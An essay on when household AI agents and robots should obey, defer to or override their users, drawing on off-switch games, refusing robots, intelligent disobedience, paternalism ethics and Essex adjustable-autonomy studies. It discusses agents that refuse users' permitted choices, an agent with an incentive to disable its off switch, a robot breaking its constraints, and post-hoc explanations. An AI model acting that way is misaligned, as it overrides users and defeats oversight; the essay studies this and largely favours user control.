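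It also proposes a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order during an opening period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it finds the weights that make the order most probable and tests whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. A robot with an adequate list of features should nearly always pass. If it often fails, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. The lamp agent would fail as soon as the user asked for half brightness. Simulated robots with the check did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The Essex room's monitoring period did not test whether its inputs could express what the occupant wanted.

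None of this work involved human subjects. The main analysis also assumes that the person's preferences never change and that one decision has no effect on the next, and neither assumption holds in a house over a winter. The paper argues that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err towards obedience.

### When an uncertain agent should defer

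Members of the same Berkeley group had already studied the reverse situation, in which the agent plans to act and the person may want to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let the plan go ahead or switch the robot off. A heating agent faces much the same choice when it can either lower the temperature without telling the user or give notice with a cancel button.

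Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent sees a 60 per cent chance that lowering the heating would benefit the user by 4 units and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm her by 4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4, or 0.8, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the agent gives notice first, the user's decision gives it information it did not have. If she always decides correctly, she allows the change when it is good for her and cancels it when it is bad, so giving notice is worth 0.6 × 4, or 2.4.

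Waiting is still worth 1.2 if the user decides wrongly 30 per cent of the time, but it stops helping when she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, which is also how often the agent expects to be wrong. When the stakes are equal in both directions, the agent should wait as long as the user's error rate is lower than its own. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should therefore wait only for a user who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

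Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person chooses rationally, a robot that is unsure whether its plan would help her always does better by letting her decide. If she makes mistakes, whether the robot should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how well her decisions serve her interests. Their extreme example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

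The result supports user override for most adults, but it poses a problem for people who have lived with an agent for a long time. An agent has reason to defer because it is uncertain, and learning reduces that uncertainty. After three years in a house, it will usually be more confident in its estimates than it was in the first week, and so have less reason to wait for an answer. That confidence may not be justified, since the lamp agent that could not represent a wish for half brightness might become more certain every evening that its user wanted the light full on.

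Designers could program an agent to be less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens its incentive to defer to the user but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can't find out what the person wants in any other way. If it could, as an agent in a house full of sensors can, it might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it could and then decide for itself.

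### Refusing with a reason

These models compare the value of obeying a command with the value of doing something else, but they leave out what happens when the agent refuses and the user replies. Briggs and Scheutz (2015) built a robot that could hold that conversation. Their paper, *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, lists five conditions for accepting a command: the robot must know how to do it, be physically able to, be free to do it now, have an obligation to the person who asked, and break no norm by complying.

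The software checks these in order. It first establishes that the sentence is a directive addressed to the robot, then looks for a plan that would carry it out. If it finds none, the robot answers that it does not know how. It then decides whether to adopt the goal, using the rule

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can ask for most things, but only an administrator can ask for certain reserved ones. Any agent has permission to leave a goal undone if the action required could harm someone. If the robot adopts a goal but fails to achieve it, it looks up the cause and reports it.

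An agent overrides its user when it makes her wait for another job to finish, tells a child that only a parent can unlock the front door, or declines to start a heater because a curtain is hanging over it. A refusal because the lamp is missing or its bulb is dead is not an override.

In the demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot near the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, and it said so. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward at the next command.

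The person could still make the final decision here, but had to give a reason. This fits the rule for obeying and overriding, because a user who insists after hearing the objection provides new evidence that the command is sound. Suppose that users who hear the objection repeat a sound command nine times in ten and a mistaken one only once in ten. If the user repeats the oven command, the chance that it is a mistake falls from 1.9 to about 0.2 per cent, which is below the threshold for overriding. An agent that refuses however often the user insists ignores that evidence. The figures would be different for someone who could not take in the warning, who might repeat a mistaken command as readily as a sound one.

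The robot had no means of checking the promise, and a household agent that accepted any reason would offer little protection. The robot itself was also in danger in the demonstration, and the safety rule covers harm to any agent, including the machine. An appliance built on the same rule could refuse its owner to avoid damaging itself. Briggs and Scheutz present the exchange as a proof of concept and say that systematic evaluation was still to come. Briggs, Williams and colleagues later argued in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* (2021) that the phrasing of a refusal matters too. A benchmark on the subject, *When Robots Say No*, appeared in 2025.

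### What guide dogs know

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a blind handler's command to go forward when a car is coming. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) takes this as a model for software, using five steps she developed with Peter Stone. The agent holds standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe. It interprets what the handler wants at the moment, infers how the handler plans to get it, and checks that plan against both the standing objectives and the handler's immediate goal. If the plan conflicts with either, the agent mediates, which can mean asking, proposing another plan or, if necessary, overriding the command.

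A user in the kitchen might tell her agent to close the garage door, not knowing that someone has left a car engine running inside. The immediate objective is to close the door, and the standing objective is to keep the household safe. The agent infers that she is shutting up the house for the night. A simple obstacle check would let the door close because its path is clear, but exhaust would then build up in the garage. The agent could leave the door open, tell her about the engine, and offer to close the door once the engine is off.

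Mirsky distinguishes intelligent disobedience from command rejection, which concerns whether to carry out a single directive. In intelligent disobedience, the agent also considers the plan behind the directive. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage, and suggest another way before they set off. Mirsky acknowledges that Briggs and Scheutz's robot already considered the consequences of obeying, so the difference is how far ahead the agent looks. Looking further ahead requires more guessing, since the user may be closing the garage for some other reason. An agent that objects to the first step because of what it expects at the fourth will object more often than it should.

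Mirsky proposes a scale of such disobedience that rises with the agent's autonomy. An agent with occasional autonomy can ignore an unsafe instruction, as a guide dog does at the kerb. One with full autonomy under constraints can break those constraints. Her example is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The Essex room's emergency rules could also open the doors, but its designers wrote them in advance. An agent that chooses for itself which limits to break is harder to delegate to, because a user who tells it never to unlock the back door would want to know which emergencies it would treat as exceptions.

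The guide dog has authority because it can see the car when the handler cannot, and the handler knows this. The garage agent is similar because it has a sensor where the user has none. The comparison does not apply to an agent that holds the heating at 20 °C because its makers believe cool bedrooms are healthier. The user can feel the temperature as well as the agent can measure it, and the disagreement is about what she should want.

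*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide-dog case as a game between a leader, who proposes an action, and a follower, who obeys or disobeys. The leader can tell which actions reach her goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The leader gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if she is harmed. The follower gains 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. When both play optimally, the follower disobeys only harmful proposals, and the leader reaches her goal whenever a safe path to it exists.

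If no safe path to the goal exists, the leader and follower can end up in what the paper calls a safety trap. No available action reaches the goal, and every harmless action leads to another state with the same problem. The leader keeps making proposals, and the follower earns a reward each time it blocks a harmful one. For example, a user might want to dry her clothes for the morning. The agent would be right to refuse to run the tumble dryer with a full lint filter or to switch on the heater beside the clothes rack, but her clothes would still be wet at midnight.

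Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in not having to reward the follower for reaching the goal, because a designer can then build it to focus only on safety. But a follower rewarded only for prevention has no reason to help the leader out of a trap or keep her from walking into one. The follower also can't make suggestions in the basic game. They mention alternative actions as a possible extension, which an agent would need in order to tell the user to clean the filter.

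The game also assumes that the follower recognises every hazard and that its surroundings do not change. Hornig and Mirsky concede that real systems make mistakes, and that a faulty follower in a safety trap may eventually let a harmful action through. They have not tried the game on users, though they offer it as a way to study how people react to disobedience. Its rewards would need adjusting for a home. In the version meant for training software, the follower loses 1 for obeying a harmful command, so L is 2 and K is 1 for a single decision. An uncertain follower should then disobey only when p is above one third. The chance of a real hazard after the oven alarm is 1.9 per cent, so an agent trained on those rewards would leave the oven on.

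## What a user loses when a device can refuse or reverse a choice

An agent deciding whether to override a command needs an estimate of what the user loses if the command was sound. Part of the loss is inconvenience. If the agent refuses to raise the heating above 20 °C, she may have to fetch a jumper or go back to the thermostat and try again. Critics of ambient intelligence think she also loses some of her authority to decide how her own home runs, and getting warm another way doesn't make up for that. In Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), Udo Pesch asks whether systems that make decisions without human oversight compromise people's capacity to make their own. In a household, the answer depends on what the device controls and whether the user can regain that control.

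### Gaining control and losing it

Brey grants that ambient intelligence can increase a person's control in three ways. It can make a device easier to operate, such as a stereo that starts playing at a snap of the fingers. It can give her information about her surroundings that helps her act in them. It can also do what she wants before she asks, which frees her from routine chores if it predicts her wishes correctly.

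When a device guesses wrongly what its user wants, she loses control because it acts against her wishes. Brey argues that she can lose control even when the device ends up doing what she wants. She may have to correct it first, or find that it has attached a meaning to something she did without thinking. She may also feel uneasy about contradicting a device that supposedly understands her. Brey quotes Milon Gupta, who wrote in 2002 that it was a relief to know that everything in the home, including the heating, was dumb. Gupta feared that devices people no longer noticed physically could become "psychologically obtrusive". Some people might spend their time working out how to outsmart their appliances.

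Users can also lose control to outsiders. Brey imagines a bathroom mirror that tells a man he looks tired and recommends an eight-day holiday in Hawaii, at a special price if he approves within ten minutes. He expects some devices to refuse commands on behalf of a manufacturer that fears a lawsuit or an insurer that dislikes the risk. A state might have cars programmed to keep the door shut when the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone. Outsiders can also use what devices record about a household to influence or harm the people in it. An insurer that can see every use of a heater, for example, is better placed to demand that the heater override its user.

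These losses take two forms. A user may set the temperature to 23 °C, only for the agent to refuse or reverse her choice. She may also stop deciding for herself, accepting 20 °C because the agent recommends it, until after a few winters she has no opinion of her own about how warm a bedroom should be.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called freedom from obstruction "negative" freedom and being one's own master "positive" freedom. Brey defines the terms this way but then swaps them, linking positive freedom with control over the environment and negative freedom with control over one's own thoughts. He repeats the mistake in his conclusions, where he writes that ambient intelligence can limit negative freedom by telling people what to believe and decide. Berlin would call that a limit on positive freedom. In *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (2006), Brey uses the terms correctly.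 He contrasts a king whom nobody obstructs, but who does everything to please his father, with Nelson Mandela, who kept an independent mind in prison.

The slip doesn't weaken the argument, because both losses are real whatever they are called, but they need different remedies. A dial that always works prevents the device from obstructing a user, but it doesn't help someone who no longer knows which setting she wants.

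Brey suggests that people lose some freedom even when they rely on an agent that guesses correctly, because an obedient agent that can tell them what to decide is still, in a way, their master. That seems too strong, since people rely on weather forecasts and friends' advice without losing control of their lives, as long as they can check the advice and ignore it.

### Too dull to guess, too clever to understand

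Defenders of ambient intelligence reply that a well-designed system would only add to people's control. According to Brey, such a system would have to be right, or nearly always right, about what users need and intend. Users would have to be able to correct its actions easily, and outsiders would have to be unable to influence the information it used or see private information.

Being right "nearly always" is a demanding standard in a house full of devices. An agent that makes 200 decisions a day and gets 99 per cent of them right still makes two mistakes a day. At 99.9 per cent, it makes one every five days. Most people would probably tolerate that rate if the mistakes affected a lamp, but not if they affected the front door.

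Brey doubts that any device can meet the standard and keep its user's trust. A device with limited intelligence will often act against her wishes. If it can guess them well, its reasoning may be too complex for anyone to explain. He gives the example of a device that infers that its owner wants loud 1920s jazz, or 200 bottles of Chardonnay, but can't explain why, so she has to distrust either the device or herself.

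The half-witted side of this dilemma rests largely on the limits of 2005 technology. Brey wrote that reliable guessing would need artificial intelligence that did not yet exist, and he cited critics who thought computers could never understand situations as people do. Software is now much better at interpreting vague requests, although language models still sometimes send commands to devices that a home doesn't have. Brey's other reason doesn't depend on the state of technology. People can't predict their own preferences in every future situation, and their preferences change, so a record of a user's past behavior won't contain a wish the user has just formed for the first time.

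His worry about clever devices has held up better. An assistant built on a language model can give a fluent reason for lowering the heating even if that reason played no part in the decision. Still, people don't always need an explanation to trust a device. Few know how a refrigerator regulates its temperature, but they trust it because the milk stays cold. The dilemma is weakest for a device with a narrow job whose results the user can see and reverse, and strongest when an agent contradicts her about her own wishes, because she has no outside result to check it against.

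Brey writes mostly about accuracy and outside influence, and much less about ease of correction, which may matter most for overrides. If the user can restore 23 °C with one touch and the setting holds, she can fix a wrong guess in a few seconds. But nobody wants to make 20 corrections a day, so making them easy can't fully compensate for a device that often guesses wrong.

Brey thinks designers could in principle build devices that serve only the user, but he doubts that they will, because companies were developing ambient intelligence partly as a new way to sell things. Some electricity suppliers can now lock a customer's thermostat when demand is high, which gives his doubt some support.

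### Technology paternalism and the last word

In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) ask how people can keep control in fully automated surroundings. They define the problem as the "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object owners" (quoted in Kinder, Ball and Busby, 2007, *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*). Paternalism usually involves one person restricting another for her own good. Spiekermann and Pallas add that the machine acts by itself and that its coded rules can become "absolute", so nobody can overrule them (reproduced in Nova, *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*).

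One of their examples is a car that beeps when the driver leaves her seat belt undone. She has to listen to the beeping, but she can still drive off, so the car has not overridden her decision to drive unbelted. In *Technology Paternalism*, a speech for the German BigBrotherAwards, a set of negative prizes, Tangens (2024) complains about a kettle that beeps whenever someone lifts it and cannot be muted. Both are irritations, and using the same word for them as for a device that stops someone makes the more serious complaint easier to dismiss.

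Brey recounts that in the mid-1970s, US federal law briefly required a mechanism that kept a car from starting if a sensor detected weight on a seat and the belt was undone. Heavy packages also triggered the sensor, so drivers had to buckle them in. The mechanism also failed often. Drivers fastened the belts and stuffed them under the seats, or had the device illegally removed, and some went to court. After these protests, the government repealed the law.

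Spiekermann and Pallas also cite an alcohol lock that Saab presented as a way to discourage drink-driving. Such a lock keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. It has a better justification than the belt interlock, because a drunk driver endangers other people, and protecting them isn't paternalism.

Both devices have trouble with exceptions. A police officer ignores an unbelted parcel on a passenger seat because she knows what seat belts are for. The interlock had only a weight reading, so it couldn't tell a parcel from a passenger. Programmers can allow for an exception only if they foresee it and a sensor can detect it. Nova describes the same weakness in systems that learn habits. Such a system might make an emergency call because nobody has opened the fridge for two weeks, when its owner is visiting her grandson.

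Adding an emergency button doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a father has drunk two glasses of wine and needs to drive a badly bleeding child to hospital. His car's alcohol lock can't check whether there is an emergency, so anyone could use the button to override it. Without the button, the lock would stop the father too. A compromise would be to let him drive, record that he used the button, and have a person judge his explanation afterwards.

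Bart Custers, a legal scholar at Leiden University, argues that legal systems sometimes need people to deviate from rules in order to develop, and that enforcement by technology leaves little room for this. Drivers had that room with the belt interlock because they were able to defeat it. If users could not defeat a household device at all, its makers would be less likely to find out that a rule was bad.

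Kinder and colleagues question how much of this is new. They studied road maintenance and construction in Britain, where health and safety rules already restricted workers for their own good before there were any sensors. Managers might present a satellite tracker in a van as a safety measure, while drivers treated it as a means of control, a toy or a status symbol. Managers and workers both appealed to health and safety to get what they wanted. Similarly, a parent who has always controlled the thermostat at home might just hand the job to an agent. But unlike the parent, the agent works all night, and a teenager can't persuade it to change its mind.

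As a remedy, Spiekermann and Pallas propose a general "right for the last word", under which people could normally overrule a machine's decisions and designers would consider any exception very carefully. Brey reports that Bohn and colleagues similarly wanted manual overrides at the very least. The right can't be absolute, because it would then let a drunk driver overrule an alcohol lock.

The right to overrule a device also conflicts with one of the aims of ambient intelligence, which is for technology to disappear into the background. Spiekermann and Pallas write, "If machines are controlled, then they are not calm any more." A user cannot overrule a change she hasn't noticed. Their definition of technology paternalism also refers to owners, so it doesn't cover everyone who lives with a device. A landlord might be able to overrule a thermostat that the tenant can't, and this would not count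 as technology paternalism under a literal reading of the definition. Garden Patch's *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism* summarises a proposal to widen the remedy, so that people could inspect and contest a system's decisions and leave the system altogether, as well as override it. A tenant would gain something from being able to contest a decision even if she could never overrule it.

### The man on the unsafe bridge

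Philosophers debated paternalism long before machines could override people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what trade-off, if any, exists between regard for a person's welfare and respect for her right to make her own decisions. Under Gerald Dworkin's influential definition, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy without her consent and is meant to benefit her.

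An agent that holds a bedroom at 20 °C because its makers believe cool rooms are healthier meets all three conditions for paternalism, although the aim is its makers'. If it does the same to raise an electricity supplier's profit, it still interferes without consent, but this is not paternalism because the aim is not the user's good. Kühler, in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, applies the idea to software that motivates people through positive feedback, game-like rewards and social pressure. A heating agent that used only these methods would leave the dial working, so it would threaten a user's judgement more than her ability to act on it.

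John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), describes a man about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse. Mill says that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. Liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, Mill allows no more than a warning, because only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too absorbed to think.

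Mill argued that a man about to cross an unsafe bridge may be held back if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. A user who tells her agent to close the garage door, unaware that a car engine is running inside, is in a similar position, since she doesn't want to fill the garage with exhaust. But the agent can usually warn her before it closes the door, so it seldom has Mill's justification for stopping her by force. Once she knows about the engine, her next command deserves more respect, at least if nobody else is in danger. A user who sets her bedroom to 23 °C is even less like the man on the bridge, because she knows exactly what she is asking for.

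Joel Feinberg developed this contrast into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not fully their own, such as those made in confusion or without an important fact. Hard paternalism overrides choices that competent adults make knowingly. Feinberg defended soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, and he allowed temporary interference to find out whether a choice was voluntary. This gives an agent a reason to delay a hazardous command while it asks the user a question, but not to keep refusing after a clear answer.

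It is hard to decide how much a user must know to make an informed choice, but a good test is whether a missing fact would change her mind. Few people know what an extra degree of heating costs for a night. If that alone made their choices uninformed, an agent could override almost any thermostat setting and justify it as soft paternalism. The agent can instead tell the user the cost and see whether she changes her mind. If the display shows the extra cost and she still wants 23 °C, her choice is informed enough.

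### Rules the user set for herself

Consent is harder to judge when the user made the rule herself. For example, a user might tell her agent in October never to heat her home above 20 °C, then ask for 23 °C in January. If the agent refuses, it is still overriding her decision, but whether it is also being paternalistic depends on whether her October instruction counts as consent to the refusal.

People sometimes want to bind themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows the Sirens' song will make him give one. Household automation can serve a similar purpose. *Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier research on Orthodox Jewish households that used simple automation on the Sabbath, when they abstain from operating technology directly. A family can program the lights on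 Friday so that nobody needs to touch a switch on Saturday. But the family abstains out of religious commitment, and the timer just makes that easier. They don't need a lock on the switch, and in an emergency a lock could do harm.

Most settings are less serious. One person Seymour and colleagues interviewed liked handing over simple tasks that then ran "almost like a direct debit". People set up a direct debit so that they don't have to remember a bill, and they expect to be able to cancel it. If the user's October instruction was a convenience of this kind, her January request replaces it. If she meant it to restrain her on cold evenings, the agent has a reason to refuse. The words "never above 20" fit both intentions, so the agent should have asked in October whether the limit should still apply if she later requested a higher temperature.

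Even a limit that a user sets deliberately may not suit circumstances she didn't foresee. She might limit the heating in October to save gas, then have a sick child in the house in January. The limit could have an end date, or she could be allowed to lift it after a ten-minute wait. The wait would restrain an impulse but still let her warm the house for the child.

### What users say about handing decisions over

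Seymour and colleagues studied which features make people regard a device as smart and what worries accompany those features. They surveyed 120 British owners of smart devices, 20 for each of six types, including thermostats, light bulbs and speakers. From the answers, they identified eight features, including learning, remote control and delegation. They then interviewed 15 people for 30 to 45 minutes each. Participants placed cards for these features beside pictures of the devices and discussed which features they would remove. They also considered four fictional settings, such as a home for vulnerable people and a rented flat where a landlord or another tenant had installed the devices.

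The interviewees were most willing to delegate monitoring. One described a friend whose mother had early-onset dementia and sensors on her door. When the mother went to bed with the door open, the friend got an alert on her phone at 11 o'clock and could ask a neighbour to shut it. Delegation helped the mother go on living independently, which is a strong reason not to see it only as a loss. The sensors alerted someone who could help, without overriding the mother. Other interviewees thought automation could help people who have difficulty keeping track of time, or who heat their homes to 20 °C every day without noticing the expense.

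People were more hesitant about decisions whose consequences were hard to specify, such as sending messages or ordering food. One interviewee's concern about groceries resembled Brey's dilemma. He might not want this week what he bought last week, so the device would either order the wrong things or hold far more information about him than he would like. Another interviewee thought that having everything done for her would discourage effort.

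Seymour and colleagues explain the mixed feelings with Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. The man who wanted to choose his own food valued freedom from interference, while help for people with cognitive impairments supports their ability to run their own lives. Interviewees also tended to think they had to accept a smart device with all its features or get rid of it, and few saw a way to keep only the useful ones. This matters for the user's right to the last word, because someone who can override a thermostat only by unplugging it has to give up the heating schedule to get one warm evening.

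The study interviewed few people, so it shows what people worry about better than how common those worries are. The interviewees were also independent adults. They readily accepted monitoring for older relatives, and Seymour and colleagues warn that the interviewees gave little consideration to those relatives' own concerns.

Researchers who study product adoption have begun to treat technology paternalism as something that buyers perceive. They draw on psychological reactance theory, which holds that people try to reassert a freedom they feel is under threat. A buyer who finds a thermostat too controlling might switch off its learning or send it back. So far this research has produced a framework and untested hypotheses, and little is known about how smart products affect people's sense of control. Perception is also an unreliable measure of what users lose. A kettle that beeps annoys its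 owner every morning, but a heating system that quietly delivers 21.5 °C while displaying 23 may annoy nobody.

### Small losses and a way to intervene

A defender of household agents could reply that control over a lamp matters little, and Brey partly agrees. He thinks a few devices that restrict movement do not threaten autonomy, and he accepts a vacuum cleaner that chooses its own suction. He becomes concerned when machines decide the larger aims of an activity, such as where a car should go, or when software rewrites someone's prose and she can't overrule it.

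By that test, one lowered thermostat setting is a small matter. But a house that dims the lights at 10:30 pm, turns down the heating at 10:45 and shuts off the television at 11:00 is setting a bedtime, even though each decision is as minor as the vacuum cleaner's.

Tangens considers smooth, convenient technology more dangerous than the kind that beeps, because people don't notice what they are giving up. Her example is the driver who always follows satellite navigation and never learns to read a map. Mäyrä and Vadén (2004), in *Ethics of Living Technology*, explain this kind of loss by arguing that skills depend on surroundings as well as on the person. Someone who can drive between two cities relies on the road network, and might not find the way in a helicopter. If they are right, changing a house also changes what its occupants can do. Neither work measures how much skill people lose to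 household agents, and someone who forgets how to program a boiler may not miss the skill until the agent fails.

Mäyrä and Vadén distinguish two forms of proactive computing. The strong form removes people from the process. In the weak form, most processes run unattended, but people can see what the system is doing and influence it. They favour the weak form, at least until artificial intelligence is much more capable. Drawing on work by Edwards and Grinter at Xerox, they say that occupants should know what to expect from the system, understand how it detects the conditions it acts on, and be able to override anything it does automatically.

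Control and calm are partly compatible, because occupants do not have to watch the system all the time as long as they can turn their attention to it when they need to. If it interrupts them too often, it becomes a nuisance, and if it offers too few options, they no longer feel at home. Mäyrä and Vadén recommend making clear what the technology does and how it works, and leaving the reasons for doing things to the occupants. A heating agent designed this way would show that it is about to lower the temperature because it has detected no movement for an hour, but it would not try to work out whether the user ought to be in bed.

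The principles of consistency and personalization conflict. Consistency means that similar devices should behave alike, so that people don't wait in front of an ordinary door because it looks like an automatic one. Personalization means that a home should fit its residents' habits. The importance of each principle depends on the user. Technology enthusiasts may want to alter a system in ways its designers never intended, so an off switch would not satisfy them. For an older person who needs support, consistency may matter more, and relatives or friends may share control.

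Medication shows the difference between the weak and strong forms of proactive technology. A reminder supports an older person's imperfect memory without replacing it, and leaves her to take the medicine herself. An automatic pump takes over the task, so a fault could do more harm and she has more reason to refuse it. Mäyrä and Vadén think it may sometimes be better to leave proactive technology out altogether, because it can always make people dependent on it. They worked from concepts and examples and did not test their principles in an occupied home.

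## Letting users set how much the agent may do

Mäyrä and Vadén leave designers to judge how much a home should do by itself. Researchers at the University of Essex let the occupant decide, by choosing among named levels of autonomy for the agent and changing the level at any time. The Bari butler had also varied its autonomy, but according to how much its user had delegated.

The Essex group had already built systems at both extremes. The iDorm agent learned from the occupant and acted on its guesses. In *Intelligent Environments*, Callaghan (2013) describes a later project in which the occupant programmed the home by demonstration. To make an incoming call raise the lights in her home cinema, for example, she started a learning mode, rang the house and raised the lights by hand while the system recorded her actions. Such a system doesn't have to guess, but it depends on the occupant's time,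 skill and patience, and some disabled people could not operate it at all.

### Confidence scores and four levels

Ball, Callaghan and Gardner (2010), in *An Adjustable Autonomy Agent for Intelligent Environments*, combined the two approaches in ABBA, the adjustable-autonomy behaviour-based agent. ABBA has active rules, which control devices, and potential rules, which have no effect until their confidence scores are high enough to make them active. Every rule has a confidence score, which rises when the agent detects the user repeating an action and falls slowly over time. To make the agent less autonomous, the designers cap the confidence it can give a rule by itself, so that the user has to supply the rest.

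The trials used a miniature room in which each part of the day lasted ten seconds. With autonomy at 100 per cent, the user turned the lights to full on six simulated nights. Confidence in the rule reached 96 per cent, above the required 90, and from then on the agent turned the lights up at night. With autonomy at 50 per cent, the agent reached its cap after three nights and asked the user to accept or reject the rule. The agent with full autonomy had to collect twice as much evidence, which makes sense because nobody would check its conclusion. The trials involved only one lighting rule, so they show little more than that the mechanism works.

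Ball and Callaghan then built a fuller version in the iSpace, a two-bedroom test flat at Essex, and described it in *Explorations of Autonomy* (2012). Their adjustable autonomy intelligent environment (AAIE) model has four levels, which the table applies to a user who dims her reading lamp to half brightness every evening.

| Level | What the agent does | What happens to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Learns rules, activates them and changes them | After enough evenings, it dims without a command |
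| High autonomy | Learns rules, but activates or changes them only if the user confirms | The user sees a proposed rule and can accept, edit or reject it |
| Low autonomy | Suggests rules when the user asks | The user writes the rule, with suggestions if she wants them |
| No autonomy | Learns nothing and suggests nothing | The user writes the rule herself |

In the paper's example, a rule needs a confidence of 0.9 to become active. A new rule starts at about 0.1 and gains 0.1 each time the user repeats the action. Ignoring the slow decline over time, the lamp rule would become active on the ninth evening at full autonomy. At high autonomy, the agent would reach its cap of 0.75 on the eighth evening and need the user's approval for the remaining 0.15.

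Users changed the level for each device separately on an iPad. Ball and colleagues had earlier compared this arrangement to a mixing desk, with one slider for the heating, another for the lights and so on. The user moves all the sliders to change the whole house. Ball and Callaghan explain that the flat offered fixed steps instead of a smooth slider because an agent's work has only a few points at which a user can take over.

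The AAIE model also keeps the iDorm's principle that "the user is king". The user can write rules at every level, and her rules have a permanent confidence of 1. The agent therefore cannot let them lapse, but it gives an old instruction the same weight as a new one. A rule she wrote in October that the heating must never exceed 20 °C would still be at full strength in January, whereas a rule the agent had learned would have weakened if nothing had triggered it.

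The autonomy levels determine who makes the rules, but not what happens when an active rule conflicts with a command. A house set to no autonomy can still turn the heating down at ten o'clock if the user once wrote a rule telling it to.

Learned rules have a different weakness. A rule gains confidence whenever it affects the room, so one that dims the lamp every evening gets stronger even if the user immediately turns the lamp back up. The published model doesn't penalize a rule that the user corrects. It passes a user's action to the learning component only if no active rule responds, so the agent may learn nothing from the correction.

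Users cannot change some rules, whatever level of autonomy they give the agent. Callaghan describes "fixed" behaviours that a building's stakeholders set permanently, for health and safety or for security. He points out that some functions have to be kept out of the occupant's control because she may not own the building. A tenant who set every slider to no autonomy could therefore still be subject to her landlord's rules.

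### Choosing levels for an imagined home

Before building the flat's system, Ball and Callaghan ran an online survey, reported in *Perceptions of Autonomy* (2011), which received 159 responses over three months. Respondents watched an animated film explaining the four levels and imagined living in a smart home. They were mostly young and used to computers, with 68 per cent aged 35 or under and 56 per cent having some or a lot of programming experience.

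When respondents rated each level of autonomy in general, over 80 per cent called programming everything themselves useful or very useful, compared with about 60 per cent for full autonomy. The order changed when they said how they would like to manage particular systems. The table gives the rounded percentages for the 152 people who answered.

| System | None | Low | High | Full | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
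| Lighting | 13 | 29 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Heating | 13 | 30 | 39 | 16 | 1 |
| Entertainment | 28 | 37 | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| Security | 13 | 29 | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Energy monitoring and regulation | 3 | 28 | 39 | 28 | 1 |

The no-autonomy level was the favourite in the general question but came last of the four for every system except entertainment. Ball and Callaghan suspect that managing a whole house began to look daunting once people thought about it in detail. The form of the questions may also explain part of the change, because a person can find it useful to be able to program the heating and still prefer not to do it.

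More than half of the respondents chose high or full autonomy for security, but the survey's example was a system that locks the doors and windows when nobody is home, which doesn't override anyone's decision. Respondents might have answered differently about an agent that could refuse to unlock the door.

Over 80 per cent of participants thought it would be useful or very useful to set the agent's level of autonomy separately for different parts of the home. Some wanted to see the agent work well before they gave it more autonomy. Others doubted their own ability to run such a home and would start with a more autonomous agent, then reduce its autonomy as they became more confident. Any starting level a manufacturer chooses will therefore suit one group better than the other.

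### Trying the levels in a test flat

The Essex group next had 20 people use the adjustable agent in the iSpace. Half were women, all were between 20 and 45, and most had a university education. Unlike the survey respondents, 80 per cent had never programmed, and 75 per cent had not heard of smart homes.

Participants completed three short tasks on the iPad. They began with simple rules for the curtains, lights, air conditioning and television. Next they added conditions such as the time, for instance to keep the lights off in daylight. In the last task, the rules also depended on where the user was or what she was doing. Interviewers then asked which levels they had chosen, why, and whether their preferences had changed during the tasks.

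As in the survey, people wanted direct control of entertainment and readily delegated the air conditioning. They expected the agent to cope with devices whose use follows the clock or the weather, but doubted that it could learn what they felt like watching. The consequences of a mistake also mattered. Many would leave the lights to the agent because an error would do little harm, but they worried that it might open the curtains at an embarrassing moment. A curtain is no harder to operate than a lamp, so technical difficulty alone does not predict where people want control.

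The high-autonomy setting removed much of people's discomfort with full autonomy. They liked that the agent "put it in writing first", because they could reject a rule before it took effect. But some expected frequent proposals to annoy them, the same problem that makes an oven alarm's questions less useful. Others said they would lower the agent's autonomy when visitors came, so that it would not learn from guests or run private routines in front of them. The no-autonomy setting also eased some people's privacy worries, because it stopped the agent from monitoring that part of the home.

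These participants had used a working system, so their answers are more informative than the survey's. But they were choosing levels for a laboratory flat they would leave after the session, so someone who approved a curtain rule, for example, didn't have to live with it on weekends.

### Who writes the program

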